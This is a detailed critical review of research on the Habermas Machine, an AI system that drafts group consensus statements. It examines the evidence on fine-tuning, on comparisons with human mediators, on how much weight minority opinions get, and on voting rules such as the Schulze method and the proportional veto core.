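The 2024 results seem to suggest that fine-tuning helps. Tessler and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Chinchilla with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model, and found evidence that the fine-tuned Chinchilla performed better. They suggested that fine-tuning a larger model would improve the results further.

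According to the *Habermas Machine* explainer, this comparison tested how well Gemini and the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model could predict participants' rankings. It didn't test which model writes better statements. The researchers tried two ways of getting a ranking from Gemini. In one, they gave it a member's opinion and measured the probability it assigned to the text of each candidate statement. In the other, they showed it all the candidates and asked it to rank them. Both methods did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model at predicting individual rankings and the results of simulated elections.

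That result is striking because the reward model is so small. It suggests that examples of real people's rankings contained information Gemini 1.5 Pro couldn't infer from an opinion alone. But Google has since replaced that version of Gemini several times, so we can't tell from this result what a 2026 model needs.

DeepMind's public code includes a version of the Habermas Machine that runs on prompted models, with no special training. Blair and Larson ran it with Llama 3.1, the small open model from their other tests, using four drafts and one round of critique. They compared its statements with the original machine's on three questions. Their measure scores how improbable a statement is as an expression of the opinion it suits least, so lower is better. The prompted version averaged 9.67 and the original 15.69.

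This is weak evidence against the original, because the same Llama model wrote the prompted version's statements and calculated the scores. A language model tends to assign higher probability to its own style of writing than to another model's. Blair and Larson suggest that the original may have scored badly because a different model wrote its statements.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) tests a method close to the Habermas Machine's with newer models, on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and writes an opinion for them. It can also propose a candidate statement, and it ranks everyone's candidates. The Schulze method then picks the winner. The site runs on Gemini 3 Flash without special training, although users can connect agents built on other models.

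For ten deliberations, Low and colleagues compared this arrangement with other ways of getting a statement from the same opinions. The simplest was a single request to Gemini 3 Flash to read all the opinions and write one statement. Two other language models acted as judges. For each agent, a judge saw the user's profile and opinion and decided whether a method's statement represented that user better than the one from the single request. The judges also rated how ready each statement was for practical use, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Each cell in this table gives the verdict of GPT-5.4 mini first and Claude Haiku 4.5 second:

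| Method | Win rate against a single request | Readiness for use |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single request that asks for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry method | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 drafts, agents rank | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

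The Bradley–Terry method fits a score to each statement from the pairwise results, much as a reward model does in training. Replacing the Schulze method with it made little difference. In these ten deliberations, the voting rule mattered less than the source of the candidate statements, though protection against copies is still worth having because it adds almost no work.

The method in the last row is the closest to the Habermas Machine, because one central model writes the drafts and an election based on predicted preferences selects among them. Both judges thought its statements were less representative than those from a single request, so an election among drafts doesn't necessarily improve on asking a current model for a statement. One reason may be that the researchers asked for 15 drafts with distinct policy directions, which probably moved them away from what the users shared. Another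 may be that untrained agents ranked the drafts, whereas the Habermas Machine uses a reward model trained on human rankings. The agents' own candidates also had the advantage of having accumulated over weeks.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Both judges saw the same statements written in response to the request for specifics, but one preferred them 26% of the time and the other 87%. None of the scores in these later tests come from the people who wrote the opinions, unlike the ratings in both DeepMind studies.

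It is therefore unclear whether the machine needs special training, and the answer may differ between its two parts. The writing model probably needs it less than in 2022, since current models follow instructions much better than Chinchilla did. The case for a trained reward model looks stronger, because a model can follow instructions well without being able to predict how a particular person will rank several similar drafts. A direct test would have a group rank three statements from one current model: one written as a single draft, one chosen from several drafts using the model's own predicted rankings, and one chosen from the same drafts using a trained reward model.

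## Do groups accept machine-written statements more than human-written ones?

The answer depends partly on what counts as acceptance. Suppose a group of five rates two statements on the seven-point endorsement scale. Statement P gets 7, 7, 6, 6 and 2, and statement Q gets 5 ("somewhat agree") from everyone.

| Measure | P | Q | Better statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 5.6 | 5 | P |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 5 | Q |
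| Share who at least somewhat agree | 80% | 100% | Q |
| Unanimity (everyone at least somewhat agrees) | no | yes | Q |
| Head-to-head preference | 4 members | 1 member | P |

Whether a group "prefers" one kind of statement can depend on the measure researchers use. A committee that decides by majority might reasonably choose P, because four of its members like it better, but a jury that has to be unanimous can only use Q.

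Head-to-head comparisons also can't show whether people accept the winner. If all five members rate one statement 3 and another 2, the first wins every comparison, even though everyone disagrees with it. A win rate is therefore more useful alongside an absolute measure, such as the share of the group that at least somewhat agrees.

Bakker and colleagues used two of these measures to compare the full 2022 model with its prompted and unranked versions. The full model chose its drafts by their predicted mean rating, but it beat the other versions on the group's lowest rating as well. Using a mean assumes that the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". The researchers repeated the analysis with medians, which don't need that assumption, and reached the same conclusions. The measures mostly agreed, at least when machines wrote all the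 statements.

### Machine statements against members' own opinions

Bakker and colleagues also compared the full model's statements with paragraphs that participants had written. They used groups of four, with 189 people on familiar topics and 186 on topics the model had not seen in training. The model wrote three statements from each group's four opinions. Each participant then rated those statements and the other three members' opinions, which were shown without names.

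For each participant, the researchers compared the average rating of the statements with that of the opinions, and the participant's favourite statement with their favourite opinion. The table gives the model's win rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average opinion | 78% (75–80) | 76% (74–79) |
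| Best statement against best opinion | 65% (61–69) | 59.5% (56–63) |

When a group disagrees, statements can fairly easily get a higher average rating than the members' opinions. If a participant rates the other members' opinions 7, 2 and 2, and all three statements 5, the statements win by 5 to 3.67, even though the participant likes one of the opinions most. Comparing the highest-rated statement with the highest-rated opinion removes that advantage, and the model's lead shrinks. It shrinks again on unfamiliar topics. The two intervals overlap slightly, so some of that drop may be chance, but 59.5% is probably the better guide to how the model would do on a new subject.

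Bakker and colleagues also report that the model's lead in this comparison was larger on questions that divided the group (66%, interval 61–71%) than on the others (63%, interval 57–69%). The intervals overlap widely, so these figures are little evidence of a real difference.

The bigger problem is that the researchers had asked participants for their own views and reasons, not for a statement the others could accept. One opinion on speed limits, for example, mentions the lower limits "in our area", which people who live elsewhere can't really endorse. The result shows that groups usually prefer a text written for the group to one person's own opinion. A person who tried to write for the group might have done as well as the model.

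The comparison also works person by person, so the "best opinion" can be a different text for each member, but a group has to settle on one. Neither analysis shows how often the model's best statement would beat the single opinion that suited the whole group best. That would be useful to know because the model's statement for the house-price group was mostly one member's opinion.

### How often did everyone agree?

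Some members may still oppose a statement that is preferred to every individual opinion. Bakker and colleagues looked at rounds where the position statement had divided the group, and measured how often each model produced a draft that everyone at least mildly agreed with. The full model did so in 40.8% of these rounds, compared with 33.8% for zero-shot prompting, 31.9% for the unranked version and 31.6% for few-shot prompting.

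Prompting alone united about a third of the divided groups, and the full model added seven to nine percentage points. Some of those groups were only slightly divided, since a four-to-one split counted as divided.

Participants saw two drafts from each version, and the 40.8% includes every round in which either draft united the group. In practice, a group might get only one draft. If the two drafts had independent chances of success, a single draft would succeed about 23% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.23)² is about 0.41. But both drafts were written for the same people and question, so they probably tended to succeed or fail together, and the rate for a single draft is likely between 23% and 41%. The system also wrote some drafts without one or two of the members' opinions. If the researchers counted those drafts, the rate for drafts based on everyone's opinion could be higher.

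It is also unclear how the researchers treated neutral ratings. They describe unanimity as every participant at least somewhat agreeing, but the formula they give for the share of a group in agreement is

n(r > 4) / [n(r > 4) + n(r < 4)],

where n(r > 4) is the number of members who gave a rating above 4 ("neutral") and n(r < 4) is the number who gave a rating below it. This leaves out anyone who was neutral. Ratings of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4 give a share of 100%, although only one of the five members agrees.

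The smoking example shows that this can matter with real ratings. The unranked version's draft, which would have banned smoking in homes with children, received one "agree", one "disagree" and two "neutral" ratings. A quarter of the group agreed with it, but the formula gives one half. If the researchers used the formula to count unanimous groups, some of those groups included members who had not agreed with the statement. Only about 5% of the ratings of position statements were neutral, but a carefully balanced compromise may well receive more.

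Bakker and colleagues don't report how often one member's opinion united a divided group. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the model's 40.8% is better than people would manage.

### The comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues tested statements that people wrote for the group, which the 2022 study had not done. They recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each group as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each one the group preferred. The bonuses could add roughly half to a mediator's base pay. The researchers publicly registered the sample size and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

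Each group discussed four questions. For each question, the members read one statement from the Habermas Machine and one from their mediator, then rated and ranked them. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's estimated share was 57.5% in a statistical model that allowed for repeated answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%.

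The machine's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. These percentages describe individual members' choices. If each of five members independently had a 56% chance of preferring the machine's statement, a majority of the group would prefer it in about 61% of rounds and the mediator's statement in the rest.

Participants also tended to rate the machine's statements higher than the mediator's. For endorsement, the odds of a rating at or above any given point on the scale were 1.36 times as high for the machine's statement as for the mediator's. For quality, they were 1.54 times as high. For example, if half of the participants at least agreed with the mediator's statement, about 58% would at least agree with the machine's. If half gave the mediator's statement a certain quality rating or higher, about 61% would do so for the machine's.

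The *Habermas Machine* explainer says the system slightly outperformed human mediators, which seems about right. The mediators were amateurs with a financial incentive to do well, and Tessler and colleagues gave them some training, although the explainer calls them untrained.

### Was the contest fair?

The human mediators in this experiment lacked a professional's years of practice in finding words that hostile parties will sign. It is hard to say how much that practice would have helped, because professionals do much of their work in conversation, while these mediators wrote a text from a few paragraphs.

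The researchers also left out the critique round for both the mediators and the machine, so they compared only first statements. Members usually preferred the machine's revised statements to its first ones, and a human mediator might gain as much or more from reading the members' objections.

The machine had the advantage of its simulated election, whereas the mediator submitted a single draft without any prediction of how members would rank it. This is a fair way to compare two methods of getting a statement, but less fair for comparing two writers, since a mediator who could test several drafts on the group would probably do better too.

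Length is a more serious problem. The machine's statements averaged 125.9 words and the mediators' averaged 105, although the researchers had run several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. A 20% longer statement can cover more of what the members wrote, and people may also favour longer texts regardless of content. Tessler and colleagues found that length affected all three measures (rankings, endorsement ratings and quality ratings). When they controlled for length, the machine still had an advantage on endorsement.

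The machine-written statements kept their advantage on endorsement after an adjustment for length, but the article reports no such result for rankings or quality. The 56% figure comes from rankings, so some of that lead may be due to length. The endorsement result is better evidence because endorsement is closest to what we mean by acceptance, but the article doesn't give the size of the advantage after the adjustment.

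Adjusting for length can also overcorrect. If the machine's statements are longer because they include one more member's concern, the extra words are part of the reason the group accepts them. Giving the machine and the mediator the same word limit would be a cleaner test.

### Better agreement or better prose?

The machine's lead over the mediators was somewhat larger on quality than on endorsement. That isn't surprising, because the researchers had trained the writing model on drafts with high quality ratings. But the difference raises the possibility that the machine's statements won support because they were well written, and that the machine was no better than the mediators at finding a position the group could share.

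The same question applies to the 2022 results. The full model's statements received more "excellent" ratings for quality than those of the other versions, but Bakker and colleagues concede that they don't know exactly why people preferred them.

Quality can't be the whole explanation, though. When the 2022 system left out a member's opinion, that member tended to agree with the draft less than the others did, but rated its quality about the same. So endorsement depends partly on the position a statement takes, and participants could to some extent distinguish agreement from quality.

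Good prose is enough for an organiser who needs a text that a group will sign. But if groups prefer the machine's statements only for their prose, this preference doesn't show that the machine finds agreement that people miss. Researchers could test this by having a language model polish each mediator's statement without changing its position, then asking the group to compare the polished version with the machine's. If the machine's lead disappeared, the mediators had found the common ground just as well and had only expressed it worse. Neither study included this comparison.

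Participants' beliefs about machines may also have affected their ratings. In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that participants trusted the Habermas Machine because it seemed objective, according to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*. They argue that this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model.

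Groups could plausibly accept a statement more readily when they believe a machine wrote it, and the researchers told participants that an algorithm wrote the group statements. A bias against machines is also possible, and Tessler and colleagues note that some people object in principle to a computer generating political ideas. To test for either bias, researchers could show people the same statement, telling some that a person wrote it and others that a machine did.

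### What did outside raters think?

Tessler and colleagues also asked 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions to judge the machine's and the mediators' statements. These outside raters assessed nine aspects of quality, and the article describes the following results:

| Judgement | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | machine better | 0.001 |
| Illogical | machine less so | 0.022 |
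| Represents the writer's own opinion | machine less so | 0.028 |
| Captures the majority's view | machine better | 0.037 |
| Gives a fair summary of the opinions | no detectable difference | – |
| Includes the minority's view | no detectable difference | – |
| Polarising | no detectable difference | – |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference between the machine and the mediators. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant, but with nine independent comparisons, there is a 37% chance that at least one will fall below 0.05 by luck. A common and rather strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.0056. Only the result for clarity and informativeness is below that. The other three are probably not all luck, but they are weaker evidence. The article also reports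 no adjustment for length in these ratings, and longer statements can include more information.

Tessler and colleagues write in their abstract that outside judges gave the machine's statements higher ratings for "perceived fairness". The results in the table don't support this in the ordinary sense of "fairness". The judges saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority. They thought the machine was better at capturing the majority's view, but a statement can do that and still be unfair to everyone else.

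The claim of fairness seems to rest on the finding that the machine's statements looked less like their writer's own opinion than the human mediators' statements did. That is an advantage, because a mediator picked from the group has views on the question and may write them into the statement. But "impartial" describes this advantage better than "fair", and Tessler and colleagues use "impartial" in their 2026 paper.

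The abstract is also misleading about who made these judgements. Tessler and colleagues write in it that participants rated the machine's statements as "more informative, clear, and unbiased", and give the number of participants as 5,734. According to the results section, the 155 outside raters judged clarity and informativeness, and the preference for the machine's statements over those of human mediators came from the experiment with 439 people.

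Later accounts have repeated and expanded these claims. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to scale up deliberation, reports that the machine's statements scored higher for fairness and that all 5,734 participants were a representative sample of UK residents. The researchers recruited only the 200 members of the virtual citizens' assembly to represent the population, and those members never compared the machine with a human mediator.

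### Would the result hold elsewhere?

Both DeepMind studies relied on UK residents, mostly from a crowdsourcing platform. Bakker and colleagues found that their model's benefits were clearest at the top of the rating scale, perhaps because the participants were so similar. The training sample for the Habermas Machine also had too few people over 65.

Tessler and colleagues reweighted their crowdsourced samples to correct for demographic imbalance and got similar results. Their virtual citizens' assembly, which matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics, endorsed the machine's statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced groups had. The researchers say they know of no reason why the findings should depend on anything distinctive about the UK.

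This is fairly reassuring about the mix of people within the UK, but less so about countries or communities with more hostile divisions, where members may reject a text because of who else has accepted it. The groups' endorsements also had no effect on policy, and people may be more willing to endorse a compromise when it has no consequences for them.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators in another country. In the closest later experiments, language models instead facilitated live discussions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) compared human and language-model facilitators of group decisions. On a five-point scale, groups rated the language model 0.41 points higher for drawing out information and 0.59 points higher for summarising the discussion. They also rated it 0.38 points more distracting, and some participants complained that it repeated itself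 or made them feel rushed. The higher rating for summarising is consistent with the DeepMind results. The complaints don't apply to the Habermas Machine, because it doesn't interrupt participants.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied groups of three dividing money among charities. Participants clearly preferred having a language model as facilitator to having none, and many said its recaps gave the discussion structure. Yet the groups with a facilitator did not reach significantly more consensus. Preference measures in general call for caution, because people can like the machine's contribution without agreeing with each other any more than before.

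There also seems to be no test against professional mediators. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that human mediators are competitive with the machine in groups of up to five, the only size they tested. A machine using a current language model might well beat amateurs by more, but a professional might still beat it. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. Professionals might prefer this, but neither DeepMind study tested it.

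## Whose opinions end up in the statement?

A group can accept a statement that isn't based on its members' opinions. For example, most groups in the UK would probably endorse a sentence saying that speed limits should be sensible and that the police should enforce them. A model that learned to write such sentences could win many comparisons without using the opinions. To rule this out, researchers have to change which opinions the model reads and check whether the ratings change too.

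### Leaving some opinions out

Bakker and colleagues could test this because their 2022 system wrote some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions. All five members rated these statements without knowing whose opinions the model had read. For each statement, the researchers subtracted the excluded members' median endorsement rating from the included members' median.

On average, the included members rated the statement 0.47 points higher on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The gap in quality ratings was 0.10, and its interval (−0.05 to 0.25) includes zero. The difference between the two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0036).

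The quality ratings serve as a control, because if the excluded members had just been harsher raters, they should have marked down quality too. Resentment can't explain the result either, since they didn't know they had been excluded. So the statements depended on the group's opinions.

The effect is small, though, at less than half the distance from "neutral" to "somewhat agree". This suggests that people whose opinions were not used to write a statement found much of it acceptable.

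The average probably understates what a dissenter loses when the model doesn't read their opinion. In about half of the rounds, all five members were on the same side of the position statement, and leaving out one of five similar opinions may change very little. If it changed nothing in those rounds, the gap in the divided rounds would have to be about 0.94 points to give the same average. Even in a divided group, an excluded member may have an ally whose opinion the model did read. A lone opponent should lose the most, but the average combines these cases.

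A stricter test would be to show a group a statement written for another group that had discussed the same question. That would better show how much of the endorsement would have gone to any competent statement.

Neither test would show whether the members have equal influence. Bakker and colleagues warn that people may treat quality as a proxy for agreement, which may give confident or authoritative participants more influence over the statement.

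### How much weight does the minority get?

Tessler and colleagues tried to measure influence from the text itself. In about 77% of rounds in their three main cohorts, members disagreed at the start, so there was a minority whose influence the researchers could estimate.

The researchers represented each text as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. For every question, they embedded a short "yes" answer, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and the matching "no" answer. The line between these two points is the position axis. Projecting an opinion or a statement onto this axis scores how close it is to "yes" or "no" and discards everything else in the text.

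The scores for participants' opinions correlated at 0.64 with their ratings of the position statement, so the axis reflects people's positions. The scores for 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions, so the machine's statements were rarely more extreme than every member's opinion.

The researchers then treated each statement's score as a weighted average of the opinions' scores. If *s* is the statement's score and x₁ to xₙ are the scores of the *n* opinions, then

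s ≈ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The minority consists of the members who rated the position statement on the less popular side of neutral, and its weight is the sum of its members' weights. The researchers estimated this separately for each kind of split, such as four against one or three against two, and averaged the results.

Suppose three members oppose lower speed limits and their opinions each score 0.2, while two members support them and each score 0.8. If the statement scores 0.44, the minority's weight is 0.4, equal to its share of the group, because 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the statement scores 0.32, the minority's weight is 0.2, half its share.

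In the real groups, minorities averaged 29% of the members. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The second figure has a standard error of 0.03, or a range of roughly 0.30 to 0.42, so the revised statements probably gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, though perhaps only slightly more.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects in its critiques, and the revision moves towards the minority's view. If so, a dissenter who stops taking part, as one did in the session on compulsory voting, may lose the benefit of that revision.

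The proportional weight in the first statements is a little surprising, because the Schulze method favours the majority. It is possibly there because the writing model is given all the opinions and tends to blend them, so even the drafts the majority likes best contain some of the minority's position. But human mediators may do this too, since the outside raters saw no difference between the two kinds of statement in whether they included the minority's view.

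### What does a position on one axis miss?

The axis accounts for about 41% of the variation in participants' ratings (0.64 squared). Some of the remaining variation is noise, but opinions also contain more than a position between "yes" and "no".

A statement contains things the axis doesn't measure, such as reasons. In the 2022 example, the participant who wanted lower speed limits would seem, on the axis, to have had little influence, although two of their arguments remained in the statement. A statement can also reach a member's conclusion for reasons the member rejects, and the axis would count that as good representation.

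*DOCKET* (2026) tested whether language models can write the comments that different groups would submit on proposed American regulations, and found a similar gap between stance and content. Giving a model a persona changed the stance and style of its comments but not their content. About 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% in real comments, and claims from personal experience almost disappeared. The evidence is indirect because these models were inventing comments rather than combining people's opinions, but it shows that a text can match a group's stance while leaving out most of what its members would have talked about.

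Conditions and intensity are also hard to represent on a single scale from disagree to agree. Someone who doesn't care about speed limits may score close to someone who badly wants lower limits in towns and no change on motorways. A statement halfway between "yes" and "no" might suit the first person but be useless to the second. Dividing members at the neutral point puts those who somewhat disagree in the same minority as those who strongly disagree.

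Vague statements can make the minority seem more influential than it was. In the example with three members at 0.2 and two at 0.8, a statement that there are good arguments on both sides might score 0.5. The minority's weight would then be 0.5, more than its 0.4 share, even though the statement includes nothing it asked for. Some of the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 may therefore come from more hedging in the revised statements. Members usually preferred the revised versions, but this doesn't rule out hedging, because people can like hedged statements. To test this, researchers could list the minority's specific proposals and reasons and count how many appear in each version.

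Even if researchers measure influence perfectly, reporting only the average can hide minorities that have none. If the minority's weight is 0.58 in half of the groups and zero in the other half, the average is still 0.29. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the DeepMind result in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* and argue for a formal guarantee that covers every group. A minority whose views appear in the statement may still not persuade anyone, since members' views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

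### Do large summaries represent minorities less well?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of hundreds of opinions. For each of ten questions, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Half the questions were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping, and half had two opposing sides, such as whether to accept more refugees.

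Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, then wrote 750 summaries from subsets of these opinions. Six new people judged each summary, or 4,500 in total. Each first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it reflected their own perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They were therefore judging whether a summary of other people's opinions represented them, whereas members of the DeepMind groups usually rated a text based partly on their own words.

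The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then used it as an automatic judge to score summaries from 18 language models. The average score over all four criteria ranged only from 0.550 for the weakest model to 0.622 for the best. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

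To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who answered "yes" as the minority. The language models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question.

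Every model's summaries scored lower on representing minority opinions than on representing the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The 0-to-1 scale covers eight points of the researchers' original scale, so 0.08 is equivalent to about 0.64 points on the five-point rating. It is also slightly more than the difference in average score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The researchers think the gap was larger on tariffs because fewer people held minority opinions on that topic, which made those opinions easier to overlook.

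The scores come from the automatic judge, though, and its predictions of how well a summary represents someone correlated at only about 0.5 with people's actual ratings. It may be less accurate for unusual opinions, because its training data contained fewer of them. Some of the gap could therefore come from the judge's errors rather than from the summaries.

Such a gap also doesn't prove bias by itself. If 900 people hold one view and 100 hold another, an accurate summary will mostly describe the first view, and the 100 will reasonably say it reflects their perspective less. To show that a summary neglects a minority, researchers would need to compare it with one that gives each view its proper share of attention, and people disagree about what that share should be.

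Zhu and colleagues also list sensitivity to the order of the opinions as a finding. Their main results cover the number of opinions, the type of question and the choice of model, but not order, so this claim needs separate evidence. Any order effect would matter less in the DeepMind systems, because the 2022 model shuffled the opinions for every draft.

The study's task differs from writing a consensus statement for a small group in several ways:

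| | Habermas Machine | Zhu and colleagues' minority test |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions per text | up to 5 | 1,000 |
| Purpose | a text the group will endorse | an overall summary of comments |
| Method | trained writer, simulated election, critiques | one request to a general-purpose model |
| Minority | members on the less popular side of the question | people who believe most Americans disagree with them |
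| Measure | weight on a yes–no axis | predicted rating of representation |

The two results are therefore compatible. One dissenter in a group of five supplies a fifth of the opinions, so their proportional share of a 125-word statement is 25 words, enough for a sentence about their main concern. If 20 people out of 1,000 share a concern, their proportional share of a 300-word summary is six words. A system could treat minorities proportionally in both groups and still leave the 20 people with almost nothing they would recognise.

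The small-group result therefore doesn't guarantee that minorities will do well in a large consultation. Zhu and colleagues tested neither the Habermas Machine's trained models nor its critique round, so their large-scale result doesn't show that it neglects minorities. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for AI-supported deliberation and cite the 2025 study as evidence that summaries often under-represent minorities. Pei and Pentland also worked on that study, so the citation is not independent confirmation.

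### What have later measurements found?

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports a more favourable result for short texts. In its experiment, AI agents based on legislative records from 2003 to 2023 stood in for lawmakers. A language model wrote statements of up to 200 tokens (usually somewhat fewer than 200 words) meant to bridge the agents' differences. The agents then rated these statements and their party's press releases. In general, the statements covered more of the range of views within a party than its full-length press releases did, although the advantage varied across the political spectrum. Press releases are a weak baseline, because parties write them to present a united front. Also, no real lawmaker rated either text.

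Simulated raters are a weakness in much of this work. Zhu and colleagues found that ratings from general-purpose language models never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings. Low and colleagues added their second judge after finding that the win rates from a single GPT judge changed considerably depending on which model had written each statement.

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 96 participants in South Korea, in 24 groups that each had three senior members and one junior member in the minority. In one condition, the junior member could privately send a view to an AI system, which paraphrased it and mixed it with its own counterarguments to hide who had written it. Junior members took part more, but they reported feeling less safe speaking up and less satisfied. The senior members discounted the messages because they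 came from a machine, and the junior members felt ignored even though the system had passed on their views.

These groups were making company decisions in live discussion, and the AI spoke for only one side. The majority might not disregard a consensus statement in the same way, because it is presented as the whole group's text. But neither a weight on an axis nor a predicted rating would have detected the problem, since the minority's view was in the messages and the majority disregarded it.

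## Which statement should count as common ground?

In the Habermas Machine experiments, minorities had a fair amount of influence on average, but the procedure doesn't guarantee influence to any particular group. Chooi and colleagues attribute this to the voting rule, the Schulze method, which picks a winner from head-to-head results and favours majorities in two ways. A statement that beats every other statement head to head must win. And if more than half of the members rank some set of statements above all the rest, the winner must come from that set. In both cases, a majority of 51% is enough, however much the other 49% dislike the result.

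Whether this is a fault depends on what the group is choosing. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and forty rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *a* wins a majority vote, but forty people rank it last, and nobody ranks *b* last. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for *a*, because 60% of the public would keep challenging *b*. If they are meeting times, *b* is better, because *a* would leave the hall half empty. If they are settlements of an armed dispute, *a* is unlikely to stop the violence. Choosing a consensus statement seems more like choosing a settlement than choosing a president.

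Chooi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a language model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. The members see the neutral drafts as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one. The insulting draft beats each of the others head to head, so it wins under the Schulze method.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because near-copies of a draft can't split its support. Here that property works against the minority, because the 99 neutral drafts count for no more than one would. Chooi and colleagues also call the property brittle, and cite an election in which the Schulze method failed to protect near-copies.

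### The proportional veto core

Their alternative comes from the economist Hervé Moulin, who in 1981 proposed giving every part of a group the power to veto options in proportion to its size. Take a group of *n* members and some coalition T within it. The coalition can block statement *a* if there is a set of statements S such that

- every member of T prefers every statement in S to *a*, and
- S makes up a share of all the statements greater than 1 − |T|/n, where |T| is the number of members in T.

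The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, restate the blocking rule as follows. A coalition can block a statement *a* if *a* and all the statements that at least one member ranks below it make up a smaller share of the statements than the coalition does of the group. Roughly, 30% of a group can reject a statement that its members agree is in the bottom 30%.

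The 49% who object to the insulting draft can easily block it, because they need to prefer more than 51% of the drafts to it and they prefer 99%. Any minority larger than 1% could also block it if its members all preferred those 99% of drafts to it.

Suppose a group has ten members, and the model is equally likely to write each of ten statements. Seven members rank statement A first and three rank it last, so A wins every head-to-head vote by 7–3. But the three prefer all nine other statements, which make up 90% of the total. Three members can block a statement if they prefer more than 70% of the statements to it, so they can block A. Any two of them could also block it, because two members need more than 80%, but one alone couldn't, because one member needs more than 90%.

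Suppose the same three members rank statement B first and the other seven rank it second. The seven prefer only A to B, which is 10% of the statements, and they would need to prefer more than 30% to block B. No other coalition can block it either, so B is in the core. If B is chosen instead of A, the seven get their second choice rather than their first, and the three avoid their last choice.

The protection can be weaker in a group the size of DeepMind's. In a group of five, a lone dissenter can block a statement only if they prefer more than 80% of the statements to it. With 16 drafts, that means at least 13, so the dissenter can exclude their three least favourite. But members of these groups ranked only four statements themselves. A dissenter can prefer at most three of the four, or 75%, to the remaining one, so even under a veto rule a lone dissenter could not block any of them in that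 final vote. Two members who agreed on the worst statement could exclude it.

The core often contains several statements, so it doesn't fully settle which one to choose. When Ianovski and Kondratev generated random rankings of four candidates by five voters, the core contained about 47% of the candidates on average. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the statement in the core with the most points under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. There are also intermediate rules. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), for instance, uses a setting that trades majority power against minority protection, and places the proportional veto core at the protective end.

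Rankings also don't show whether anybody accepts the winner. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three voters and four candidates, a, b, c and d. One voter approves of b and c, another of b and d, and the third of c and d. If each voter ranks a third and the other candidate they don't approve of last, the vetoes remove b, c and d, and only a is left in the core. Nobody approves of a, although two of the three voters approve of each of the others. A group could therefore have a statement in the core that every member would rate below "neutral". Halpern and colleagues propose a version of the veto principle for approval ballots that gives more protection to voters who approve of more candidates. The endorsement ratings that the DeepMind researchers already collect could serve as such ballots.

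### What if there is no end to the possible statements?

A language model can always write another draft, so we can't count all the statements and work out what share a coalition prefers. Chooi and colleagues use probabilities instead. If the model has a 20% chance of writing one of the statements in S, then S has a share of 20%. They also add a margin, ε (epsilon), so that a coalition T can block a statement only if

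μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε,

where μ(S) is the probability that the model's next draft belongs to S. The statements that survive form the ε-proportional veto core. A larger ε makes blocking harder.

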